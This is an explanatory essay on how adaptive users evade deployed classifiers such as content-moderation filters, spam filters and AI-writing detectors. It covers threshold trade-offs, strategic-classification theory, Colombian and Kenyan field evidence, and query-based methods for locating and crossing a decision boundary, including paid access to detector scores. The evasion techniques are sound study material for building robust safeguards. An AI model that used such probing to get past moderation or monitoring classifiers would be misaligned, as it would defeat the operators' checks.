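# Whether users wear down the decision boundaries of deployed AI classifiers

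## Scores, cut-offs and what it means for a classifier to degrade

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or posts that a platform allows and those it removes. Platforms, universities and AI companies run classifiers over more text and images than any staff could review. People who dislike a classifier's decision can change what they submit and try again. Since the early 2000s, engineers have worried that enough of these attempts would make a classifier much less accurate than it was at release. Whether that happens depends partly on the particular system and partly on what people mean by "accurate" and by a boundary that "shifts".

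### One post through a filter

Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a caption that abuses an ethnic group. The platform passes the post to a model trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled "hate speech" or "not hate speech". The model returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating greater confidence that the post is hate speech. If the post scores 0.93, the platform still has to decide what to do with it. Meta (2022), which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes using one model to make the prediction and a separate system to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers.

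The separate system needs a cut-off, or threshold, which is the score at which the decision changes. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a platform with two cut-offs, which automatically removes anything that scores above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a person to check. The photograph scores 0.93, so it joins the queue, a reviewer confirms the violation, and the platform takes the post down. The reviewer's verdict may later become another labelled example for the model.

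The user then rewords the caption, crops the picture and uploads the post again. This version scores 0.78 and stays up. The user has crossed the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. The boundary runs through the whole space of possible posts, and two posts with nothing in common can both score 0.8. The boundary's shape depends on the model as well as on the cut-off, which is a single number.

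The user in this example is an adaptive user, someone who changes a submission in response to the classifier's decisions. Each upload made to test the classifier is a query, and repeated, deliberate querying is optimisation pressure. The user never saw a score, only that one version was removed and another was not. TSPA notes that operators usually withhold the details of their models so that violators cannot exploit the weak points.

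### What moving the cut-off costs

A classifier can flag an acceptable input (a false positive) or miss an unacceptable one (a false negative). No real model scores every violating post higher than every acceptable one, so moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other. The invented numbers below describe 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the rule, on a platform that removes every post scoring above a single cut-off.

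| Cut-off | Violating posts removed | Violating posts missed | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 20 | 400 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 50 | 75 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 110 | 90 | 15 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 140 | 2 | 97% |

Every row uses the same model. Acceptable posts outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1, so at a cut-off of 0.50 they make up more than two thirds of the platform's removals, even though it removes only about 4% of them. According to TSPA, an operator might choose a cut-off based on the false positive rate it will accept, the number of cases its reviewers can handle, or the setting in which the classifier runs.

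In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, which is like moving down this table. He called the change "a tradeoff" and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said the change had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, meaning the estimated share of content views that broke the rule, rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in sharing, and the rise in violent content partly to its own work on reducing mistakes.

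The direction fits the table, but the effect of the cut-off can't be separated from that of Meta's other changes, because Meta also switched off some automated systems, gave others additional signals and added layers of review. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. That seems right, and it is why neither a fall in false positives nor a rise in missed posts is enough by itself to show that a classifier has become better or worse.

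### Three ways for a boundary to shift

People use the phrase "the boundary has shifted" for three different events.

Users can change their inputs while the boundary stays fixed, as with the reworded caption. TSPA also describes uploaders who speed up a soundtrack or scatter squares and glitter over a video that the platform would otherwise recognise.

The operator can also move the boundary by changing the cut-off or retraining the model. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text and images for categories such as harassment and violence. It warns them that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. If a developer blocks everything that scores above 0.8, an upgrade may change what gets blocked even though the cut-off stays the same.

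The written rule can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced a revised definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and said that the company would remove QAnon and Antifa content that also carries signals of a threat. A change like this can immediately make a correct decision wrong, even if the post and the model stay the same.

The worry about wear concerns changes in users' inputs. These changes weaken the match between the boundary and the rule it stands in for, but strictly they do not wear down the boundary itself. In one important mixed case, users also move the boundary through the operator's own retraining. TSPA describes a spammer who wants to use a word that the filter associates with spam, and who first posts a lot of useful, harmless material containing it. When the model next learns from recent posts, the association weakens and the old spam gets through.

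### Drift and adaptation, frozen and maintained classifiers

Inputs also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, as when a war breaks out and people post different pictures. This is natural drift, whereas adaptation is change in response to the classifier. The test is whether the inputs would have changed in the same way without the classifier. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) draw this distinction by pointing out that methods for handling drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself".

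That test is often hard to apply. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes a recent rise in violent content to "real world events", which is drift if that explanation is correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists coded language for drug sales among the challenges for its new systems, and this case is less clear. Dealers also have reason to hide from the police, so they would presumably use code words even on a platform with no filter. If the slang is drifting, an operator that retrains on this year's terms has caught up until the slang changes again for unrelated reasons, whereas adaptive users change their language in response to the retraining.

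How much either kind of change matters depends on whether the operator leaves the classifier as it was at release (a frozen classifier) or retrains or adjusts it afterwards (a maintained classifier). OpenAI offers its moderation model under both a dated name and a name that follows the latest version, and a developer who chooses the dated one gets something close to a frozen classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company ran its published tests on datasets available at the release in September 2024, and they do not cover more recent ones. In those tests, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a scale that summarises performance across all cut-offs and on which 1 is perfect. These scores provide a baseline, but checking whether the model has degraded would require running it again on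 new cases with a similar share of violations.

### What counts as degradation

A classifier degrades when it becomes less accurate on the cases it was built to catch, or when its operator must accept more false positives to prevent that loss of accuracy. The definition includes false positives because an operator can always hide the loss of accuracy by lowering the cut-off.

Suppose the invented platform uses a cut-off of 0.80, and users learn to phrase 40 violating posts so that they score below it. The platform now removes 110 violating posts and misses 90, the same as in the row for 0.95. But at 0.95 it wrongly removed only 15 acceptable posts, and here it still removes 75. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.60 to remove 150 violating posts again, it may also remove 250 acceptable ones. A count of missed posts alone could not distinguish this platform from one that had raised its cut-off,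 so both kinds of mistake have to be measured together over time.

Operators rarely publish both. Since late 2025 Meta has reported precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content it acted on that violated its policies. Reviewers estimate it by relabelling samples of that content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, and by mid-2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%. Precision measures wrongful removal well but evasion poorly, because posts that evade removal never enter the sample. On the invented platform, the 40 evasions raise the number of missed posts by 80% but lower precision only from 67% to 59%.

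Prevalence does reflect missed posts, but it also changes for many other reasons. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook fell in the same quarter after Meta adjusted its detection technology. A bug caused false positives to more than double for a short time. In the first half of 2026 the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to deploying large language models.

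Meta does not attribute any of these movements to users' adaptation. This is only weak evidence that adaptation is rare, because a figure could also stay steady if evasion and repair roughly cancelled out, and because Meta (2023) has said that people will keep trying to evade its technology.

### Where the worry comes from, and what it assumes

The worry developed around email, where early spam filters often used a method called naive Bayes. For each word, the filter compares how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and turns the ratio into a positive or negative weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch and add words common in legitimate mail until the total is low enough. A message 3 points over the threshold gets through with seven extra words worth minus half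 a point each. Dalvi and colleagues recount that such filters did quite well at first, but spammers soon learnt to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and found new tricks once the filters recognised the old ones. They wrote that the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand.

Economists already had a name for the general idea, Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For a classifier, the regularity is the link between a high score and a real violation, and the pressure begins when the operator starts removing posts based on their scores.

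However, the adage specifies no rate or exceptions, and spam is an unusually favourable case because the senders are commercial, send in bulk and can try as often as they like. Extending the claim to deployed classifiers in general requires four assumptions.

1. Crossing the boundary brings a reward. A spammer earns money from messages that arrive. The assumption fails where passing the classifier wins little, for instance because a person checks the case anyway, or where most people whose post disappears simply move on. If a cut-off is public and worth crossing, one would expect bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of it. A smooth spread of scores there would count against the assumption.

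2. People can learn where the boundary lies. They seldom see scores, and the author of a demoted post may not notice that anything has happened. It would count against this assumption if people who probe a classifier did no better than people who guess, if they needed more queries than the operator tolerates, or if a trick that works from one account failed from the next.

3. Crossing costs little and leaves the author's purpose intact. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps to sell the product. Meta illustrates the difference with a misleading health headline. One variant is a screenshot of the headline with a computer's menu bar across the top, which misinforms readers just as well as the original. Another changes two words and makes the headline true. If both variants pass, the filter has failed only on the screenshot; the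 author of the corrected headline has complied with the rule. Evidence that altered submissions lose their audience, demand hours of skilled work or turn into acceptable content would therefore count against the claim.

4. Repair is slow or costly. TSPA lists the expenses: machine-learning staff, labelling, storage, monitoring, and retraining at regular intervals. An operator that restored accuracy faster than a new trick could spread, at a price it could bear and without more false positives, would refute this assumption for its own system. Meta describes continuous monitoring and quick adjustment of its models, but gives no times or costs.

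The assumption about repair holds for a frozen classifier, since nobody is repairing it, so how far it degrades depends on the other three assumptions. Maintained classifiers are harder to judge. Their accuracy may stay steady because few people are trying to get through, or because the operator's staff are constantly working to keep them out.

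## Why a cut-off gives people a reason to change what they submit

A platform might score posts from 0 to 100 and remove everything at 80 or above. Two nearly identical posts can score 79 and 81, and only the first stays up, so the person who wrote the second could gain a lot from a small edit. Someone whose post scores 60 has no reason to edit it, and someone whose post scores 99 may find that no edit worth making would bring it below 80. Computer scientists call the study of this situation strategic classification. Their models give fairly exact predictions about who will edit, by how much, and how the edits will affect the classifier's accuracy.

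### The operator moves first

According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer (2011) were among the first to model the situation as a game, with spam filtering in mind. Recent theory, such as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), still uses the version from Hardt and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015).

Their game has two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury is the operator, which publishes a classifier and has to stick to it. The Contestant stands for everyone whose inputs the classifier sorts, and knows both the classifier and the cost of turning any input into any other. For each input, the Contestant picks the version with the largest gain after subtracting that cost, called a best response. The Jury scores a point whenever its decision on the altered input matches the correct label of the original.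 This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first. Going first helps the Jury because it can work out the Contestant's best response to every possible classifier before choosing one.

In the game, every change counts as a disguise because the correct label still depends on the original input. That doesn't describe an author who obeys the rule by deleting the insult from an abusive post.

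Suppose a classifier gives a post a single score *s*, and the post stays up only if its score is below a single cut-off *t*. Keeping the post up is worth *v* to its author, and each point the author takes off the score takes *k* in time or lost impact. An edit that doesn't get the score below *t* gains the author nothing, and taking off more points than necessary only adds to the loss. So the author's best response is either to leave the post alone or to take off just enough to get under *t*. Editing is worthwhile if *k*(*s* − *t*) is less than *v*, so the original score has to be less than *v*/*k* points above the cut-off. If the post is worth €3 to its author and each point takes 20 cents' worth of time or impact, editing is worthwhile when the score is less than 15 points above the cut-off.

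Everyone who edits therefore stops just on the favourable side of the cut-off, which causes bunching there. The model also predicts a gap just above the cut-off, because the people who would have scored there have all edited their submissions to get below it.

Bunching depends on the sudden jump in the reward at the cut-off. If the platform showed a post to slightly fewer people for every extra point, authors would lower their scores until the views gained from losing another point were no longer worth further changes to the post. They would still adapt, but they would stop at different scores.

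### A worked example, and who pays for the repair

Suppose 1,000 rule-breaking posts have scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, or 20 posts per point. If the cut-off is 80 and nobody edits their posts, the filter removes 400.

If every author can lower a post's score by up to 15 points, the roughly 300 posts between 80 and 95 fall just below the cut-off, and removals drop to 100. A chart of the new scores would show about 320 posts between 79 and 80, up from 20, and none between 80 and 95.

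The operator can respond by lowering the cut-off to 65. Authors whose posts score between 65 and 80 edit them to score below the new cut-off, but authors whose posts score above 80 can't lower their scores enough. The filter then removes the same 400 posts it removed before anyone started editing, so the lower cut-off fully restores its performance on rule-breaking posts.

People who broke no rule bear the cost. Suppose the platform also carries 3,000 acceptable posts, of which 150 score between 65 and 80, again spread evenly, and the rest score lower. The authors of those 150 posts could ignore the old cut-off. Under the new one, they have to lower their scores by 7.5 points on average, at a cost of €1.50 each, or lose their posts. If they all edit, the operator's records will show 400 rule-breaking posts removed and no acceptable ones, just as they did at the start. The €225 these authors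 spent would not appear in the counts of false positives or false negatives.

Milli and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average cost that people who deserve the favourable decision must pay to get it:

$$\text{burden of } f = \text{average of } \min\{\,c(x,z) : f(z)=1\,\} \text{ over everyone with } y=1$$

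Here *y* = 1 means that a person deserves the favourable decision, *x* is their original input, *f*(*z*) = 1 means that input *z* receives that decision, and *c*(*x*, *z*) is the cost of changing *x* to *z*. In the example, the burden is zero with the cut-off at 80 and 7.5 cents per acceptable post with the cut-off at 65. Milli and colleagues find that this trade-off is general. When an operator makes its rule more accurate against strategic users, the burden on the people who qualify stays the same or rises.

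Social burden counts the effort that people would need to make, whether or not they make it. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), count only the effort that people actually make. The two measures differ when an author doesn't notice the new cut-off or doesn't bother to revise a post. That author makes no effort and loses the post, so total effort can be low even when many posts are wrongly removed. Social burden seems the better measure for an operator that wants to know how much its repair burdens other people.

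The repair worked so well only because every author could take off the same 15 points. Suppose instead that half the authors can do so and the other half can't edit at all. With the cut-off at 80, the filter removes 250 rule-breaking posts. Lowering the cut-off to 72.5 brings the number back to 400, but not all of them are the same posts as before. The filter now misses 75 rule-breaking posts that originally scored between 80 and 87.5, whose authors could edit, and removes 75 that scored between 72.5 and 80, whose authors couldn't. It also removes about 38 acceptable posts from authors who couldn't edit. Scores now partly measure skill at editing, and no cut-off can separate that skill from rule-breaking.

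The operator can occasionally benefit when some users can lower their scores more easily than others. If people who write acceptable posts find this much easier than people who write abusive ones, perhaps because they lose nothing by choosing a milder word, a lowered score is a sign that the post is acceptable.

In the example, the operator needed to know only one number, the 15 points. A real classifier may use thousands of features, each taking a different amount of effort to change, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* notes that finding the best classifier is then computationally intractable in general. Hardt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting how the effort can vary, so that the best classifier is always a cut-off on something like a single score. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that under this restriction, at least one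 of any two inputs can be changed into the other with no effort. That is plausible for abuse, since making a post ruder takes no effort, but less plausible for two posts in different languages.

### A poverty score in Colombia

A welfare programme that involved no machine learning provides a good test of the model's most distinctive prediction, the pile just inside the cut-off. From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a long questionnaire about housing, utilities, family and schooling. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the scores of about 18 million people.

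For the first few years, Camacho and Conover found no reliable jump in the density of scores at 47. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 the density dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew larger in later years. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which asked about similar things but offered no benefit, and the distribution of those scores was smooth. They checked whether officials had simply become better at finding poor families, but the balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods had hardly changed.

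Families may have done some of this themselves. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions, and even borrowing and lending children. But much of the evidence points to local officials. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and one person had entered all the data. Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people nationwide whose answers were suspiciously alike. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

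The officials' reward was votes. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, rising by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in competitiveness. It was smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, where cheats presumably ran a greater risk of exposure, although Camacho and Conover call that evidence only suggestive. As the model predicts, people adapted more where crossing the cut-off brought a larger reward and carried less risk.

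However, the 45,000 people who scored 31 don't fit the pattern of people who stop changing their answers once they cross the cut-off. Stopping there makes sense only if each further point takes more effort. An official who invents a whole questionnaire can invent one that scores 31 as easily as one that scores 46. Looking only for scores bunched at the cut-off would miss this kind of manipulation, which was the crudest in the records.

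The release of the formula may not fully explain the change either. In the early years, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and mayors responded by holding more interviews before elections, particularly in 1997. People gradually learnt that they needed a low score. So the incentive to lower scores was growing at about the time that officials learnt how to do it, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed. In the published abstract, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the early timing of interviews as strategic and the later changes to scores as corrupt.

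Households can produce bunching without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a benefit cut-off in a national welfare programme in the country of Georgia, and they attribute it to the households themselves.

The Colombian manipulation also cost the equivalent of 7% of the national budget for health and social security, according to a figure from Camacho and Conover's article cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

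### Paying Kenyans to use their phones differently

The Colombian records show where the scores ended up, but nobody gave the formula to some towns and withheld it from others. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment in Kenya that varied what people knew, using rules trained by machine learning. Their 2025 paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gives the fuller results.

The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which an app uses data on how people use their phones to set how much they can borrow. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to an app's predictions about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's behaviour,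 such as calls, texts and battery use, and each week it offered a "challenge" with a cash reward.

The early weeks measured how people behave when they have nothing to gain, and how hard it is for them to behave differently. In control weeks, everyone received the same payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reports that the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective tricks, and discussed ways of changing behaviour with each recruit. The participants were therefore better prepared than most people who face a classifier.

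Participants responded to the money. For each cent of reward, the number of texts they sent rose 49 times as much as the number of people they called during working hours, although the estimate for texts is imprecise. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple counts were easier to change than complicated features, such as how much the length of a person's calls varies. People also differed in skill. Those at the 90th percentile found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th, a difference that a new cut-off can't correct.

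The researchers then trained two kinds of rule, each using at most three features, to predict traits such as a high income or a high score on an intelligence test. The standard kind came from LASSO, a common method that keeps the few most predictive features. Its rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text.

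The manipulation-resistant rule used the measured costs to choose weights that would fit best after people had responded. The calculation assumes that the difficulty of adding or giving up each further text rises by *c* cents, so a person who gains β cents per text changes the number of texts by β/*c*. With *c* at about 0.035 for outgoing texts, the standard rule should make an average participant send about 11 fewer texts a week. The resistant rule deducted only 0.107 cents per outgoing text, which should reduce the drop to about 3. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

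In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. It randomly assigned the target, the kind of rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Some saw only the target and the reward, while others also saw the formula in plain words and sliders that calculated their earnings. No one received a hidden rule for a target after seeing a disclosed one for that target.

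When participants could see the standard income rule, they made about 14 more calls than in control weeks and sent about 17 fewer texts, both in the rewarded direction. The standard errors were 13 calls and 11 texts, so neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they couldn't see the rule, they made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts. Both changes went against the rewarded direction, but again neither is distinguishable from zero. The pattern is clearer across all the rules, where 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rules were disclosed, compared with 38.5% when they were hidden.

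Björkegren and colleagues measured how far the payments were from what each person should have received, using the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. These are the errors in dollars for all the targets together.

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody manipulates | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Expected if people know the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
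| Measured, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the resistant rule, but that compares the disclosed resistant rule with the hidden standard one. Compared with its own hidden version, the resistant rule's error rose by about 11%, roughly half the standard rule's increase. An operator who used the resistant rule to protect against manipulation would accept about 2% more error when nobody manipulates.

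For the income target alone, the disclosed resistant rule had an error of 3.48 and the standard one 3.68. Each figure is based on fewer than 100 participant-weeks, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that people who know a rule will change their behaviour if they are paid more for doing so, and that this makes the rule less accurate. It doesn't test whether people bunch at a cut-off, because the payment rose steadily with the score. The percentages also may not apply to a good classifier. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income between participants, so most of the rule's error was there before anyone manipulated it. The same amount of manipulation could increase a more accurate rule's error by a much larger percentage.

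The resistant rule depends on knowing what manipulation costs, and few operators can run a months-long experiment to measure this. The researchers tried two cheaper methods. First, they asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reports a correlation of 0.75 between the costs implied by these predictions and the measured costs, although the respondents underestimated how hard manipulation was. Second, in an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) derive costs from hypothetical survey questions. Their model predicts that a disclosed income rule built on those costs would have an error of 3.64, against 3.59 with the measured costs and 3.88 for the standard rule. The survey costs did not improve the rule for intelligence. Nobody tried the survey-based rules on participants, but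 the predictions suggest that rough estimates of cost are sometimes useful.

### People who misjudge the rule

The original game assumes that the Contestant knows the classifier perfectly and always lands exactly where intended. Real people don't, and Jagadeesan and colleagues argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that this assumption makes operators too pessimistic. They propose a model of noisy response, in which people still aim for the favourable side of the boundary but random errors shift the point they aim at.

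Suppose that authors in the worked example can still lower a score by up to 15 points, but may miss their target by up to 5 points in either direction. To be safe, they aim for 75 instead of just under 80. Only posts that score between 80 and 90 can now reach the target, so 200 get below the cut-off instead of 300. Their new scores are spread between 70 and 80, which doubles the number of posts there from 20 to 40 per point. This produces a low bump instead of a narrow spike of 320 posts, and an operator could easily mistake it for ordinary variation.

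A cut-off of 70 is now also enough to remove the original 400 posts, so the acceptable posts between 65 and 70 stay up. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude more generally that, for a given limit on what people will spend, noisy response leads to less pessimistic cut-offs than the standard model. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the two models agree.

The Kenyan results support this objection. The researchers' model of best responses predicted that disclosure would push the standard rule's error up to $7.78, more than double the level without manipulation, but the measured error was $4.64. Participants may have misjudged the formula, or not bothered to do everything that would have earned them more. The limits on payment may also explain part of the difference, since nobody could earn less than 50 shillings or more than 1,000. For the resistant rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close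 to the measured $4.13, as one would expect, because that rule gave people less to gain from manipulation.

The standard model's exact numbers are therefore unreliable, and so is its prediction of an empty gap above the cut-off, since people who misjudge an edit will land there. It still holds that people who know a rule and gain from crossing it shift towards the favourable side, and that accuracy falls as a result. The social burden result also holds, because the burden is defined by what people would have to spend, regardless of how they actually behave. The prediction of bunching holds only in a weaker form, because how sharply people bunch depends on how precisely they can control their scores. Colombian officials could control theirs almost perfectly because they had the formula and could write in the answers.

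For most classifiers, a smooth spread of scores around the cut-off is weaker evidence against adaptation than it appears, because it could mean either that nobody is trying to cross or that many people are trying but misjudging how. In Kenya, the participants who couldn't see the rule were offered the same reward as those who could, but more often than not they changed their behaviour in the direction that cost them money.

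## How people find a boundary they have not been shown

Colombian officials had the formula in a pamphlet. People who face a commercial classifier seldom get that much, but they usually have some information. They may know the cut-off, have a tool that returns a score, or see only which of their submissions pass, and they can share what they learn with each other. How quickly they find a way across the boundary depends on which of these they have and on the boundary's shape.

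### From the full formula to a rumour

The formula reveals the most, because anyone who has it can work out the easiest change needed to cross the boundary before submitting anything. A score reveals the next most. Even if the tool doesn't explain the score, the user can see after each change whether the submission moved in the right direction and how far it still has to go.

A published cut-off is less useful to people who can't find out their own scores. Some universities, for example, state the AI-likelihood score above which they may take disciplinary action. A student who reads that the limit is, say, 20% learns little without knowing whether their essay would score 5% or 60%.

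A bare decision, passed or blocked, reveals less than a score does. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) measures how often an observer can tell which of two hidden facts lay behind a model's output, using nine models that choose between fixed answers and attach a probability to each. Observers who had the full output, including the probabilities, were right 11 to 24 percentage points more often than observers who had only the chosen answer. This was a privacy test in which nobody tried to get past a filter, so the numbers don't carry over, but they suggest that an operator who shows decisions and hides scores is withholding useful information.

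A leak can fit anywhere in this order, depending on what it reveals. One leak revealed a single number, the cut-off a platform used for banning advertisers, whereas a leaked model would reveal the whole boundary.

Shared guesses are the least reliable source, but they let people learn from other people's submissions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a campaign against SCHUFA, the secret German credit score, in which a data-donation platform gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the algorithm. Criminals can pool results too. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe American police guidelines that treated fast-food bags, an air freshener and a key ring with only one key as signs of a drug courier. They point out that a large drug operation has sent so many drivers that it knows more than innocent travellers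 about where drivers run into trouble.

### A restricted score for a few dollars

Users can also get scores that operators meant to restrict. Companies sell AI-writing detectors to universities, and only institutions are supposed to have access. Benjamin Moorhouse and James Jia, who teach at the City University of Hong Kong, report in Times Higher Education that numerous sellers on popular e-commerce platforms now offer students reports from the same tool their university uses. Each report costs a few dollars, and students can also buy in bulk or subscribe monthly. Moorhouse and Jia don't know how the sellers get access. Students use the report to edit their essay before handing it in, and some repeat this several times until the score reaches a level they consider "safe".

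Without the sellers, such a student would have only one query, and it could lead to a misconduct case. The sellers provide as many private queries as the student will pay for, and the university sees only the final version. Sellers promise that the tool won't archive the text, but customer complaints suggest that it sometimes does, and the student's own essay then comes up as plagiarised later.

Moorhouse and Jia think paying to have essays edited so that they pass AI detectors is becoming common, but they base this on the number of sellers and on conversations with students and colleagues. They say the size of the market is hard to know, and they give no figures on how often an edited essay passes. Some buyers presumably wrote their essays themselves and fear a false accusation. Their edits may reduce the detector's false positives, so even a large market wouldn't show by itself that detectors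 had become less accurate.

### Ten answers for 1,024 steps

A person who sees only a classifier's decisions can find its boundary quickly if the inputs they can try fall along a single scale. Suppose a lender approves any loan up to a secret limit, which is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024. An applicant asks for 513. A refusal means the limit is 512 or less, and an approval means it is 513 or more, so either answer leaves 512 possibilities. If each later request also splits the remaining range in half, ten answers always find the limit. Doubling the range to 2,048 adds only one more.

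No yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the possibilities, but a score can rule out more. If the lender returned a risk score that rose by the same amount with every euro, an applicant could calculate the limit from two scores and the cut-off.

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) extended this kind of search from one feature to many. Earlier research had assumed that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their adversary starts with one input on each side of the boundary, submits others, and learns only which side each one falls on. It is looking for the input on the favourable side that best serves its purposes, or one nearly as good. Lowd and Meek showed that this takes a manageable number of queries if the classifier is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, as the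 naive Bayes spam filter does. They demonstrated their algorithms on spam data.

"Manageable" means that the number of queries is polynomial, so it grows like a fixed power of the number of features instead of multiplying with each new one. This is possible for a linear classifier because each feature has the same weight everywhere. The adversary can start from one input and run a separate binary search along each feature to find how far that feature alone has to move before the decision changes. With 20 features of 1,024 steps each, this takes about 200 queries, although there are more than 10^60 possible combinations.

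An adversary who knows the weights can easily find the cheapest change. Suppose each unit of change to feature A takes 4 points off the total and costs €2, while each unit of change to feature B takes off 3 points and costs €1. Taking off 12 points costs €6 through A, €4 through B, and something in between through a mixture. As long as each unit costs the same as the last, the adversary should change only B.

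*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson and colleagues, 2010) generalised the result to classifiers with a convex region on one side of the boundary. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An example is a filter that blocks every message too far from a typical legitimate one, so the permitted messages form a ball. The number of queries needed is again polynomial.

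*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), an earlier version of this work, points out that an adversary can evade a classifier without learning its whole boundary, which is hard to estimate in general. The adversary only needs to find one point across the boundary that requires little change to reach. For example, a student who has edited an essay until it passes a detector may have no idea where the rest of the detector's boundary lies.

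### Why text is harder to search

Versions of a paragraph don't come in ordered steps the way loan amounts do, and replacing one word can change dozens of features at once. Many of the feature combinations that a systematic search would test also don't correspond to any text worth submitting, because the writer has to keep the meaning.

Additional features make a boundary much harder to map when it is curved. With two features, one could map it with ten halving searches, each varying one feature while holding the other at a different value. Three features would take 100 searches, and twenty would take 10 billion billion. Modern text classifiers use far more than twenty features, and there is little reason to expect a convex region on either side of the boundary, so the guarantees for linear and convex classifiers don't cover them. The operator still isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the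 adversary needs only one crossing point, and a boundary with many bends may pass close to the original text somewhere.

Noisy decisions also lengthen the search. Suppose the lender gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After a single wrong answer, the applicant searches the wrong half from then on, and all ten answers are right only 35% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 75% but requires 30 queries. Asking five times raises it to 92% and requires 50. Repetition works only if the errors are independent. If a decision depends on the account's history, resubmitting from the same account may repeat the error.

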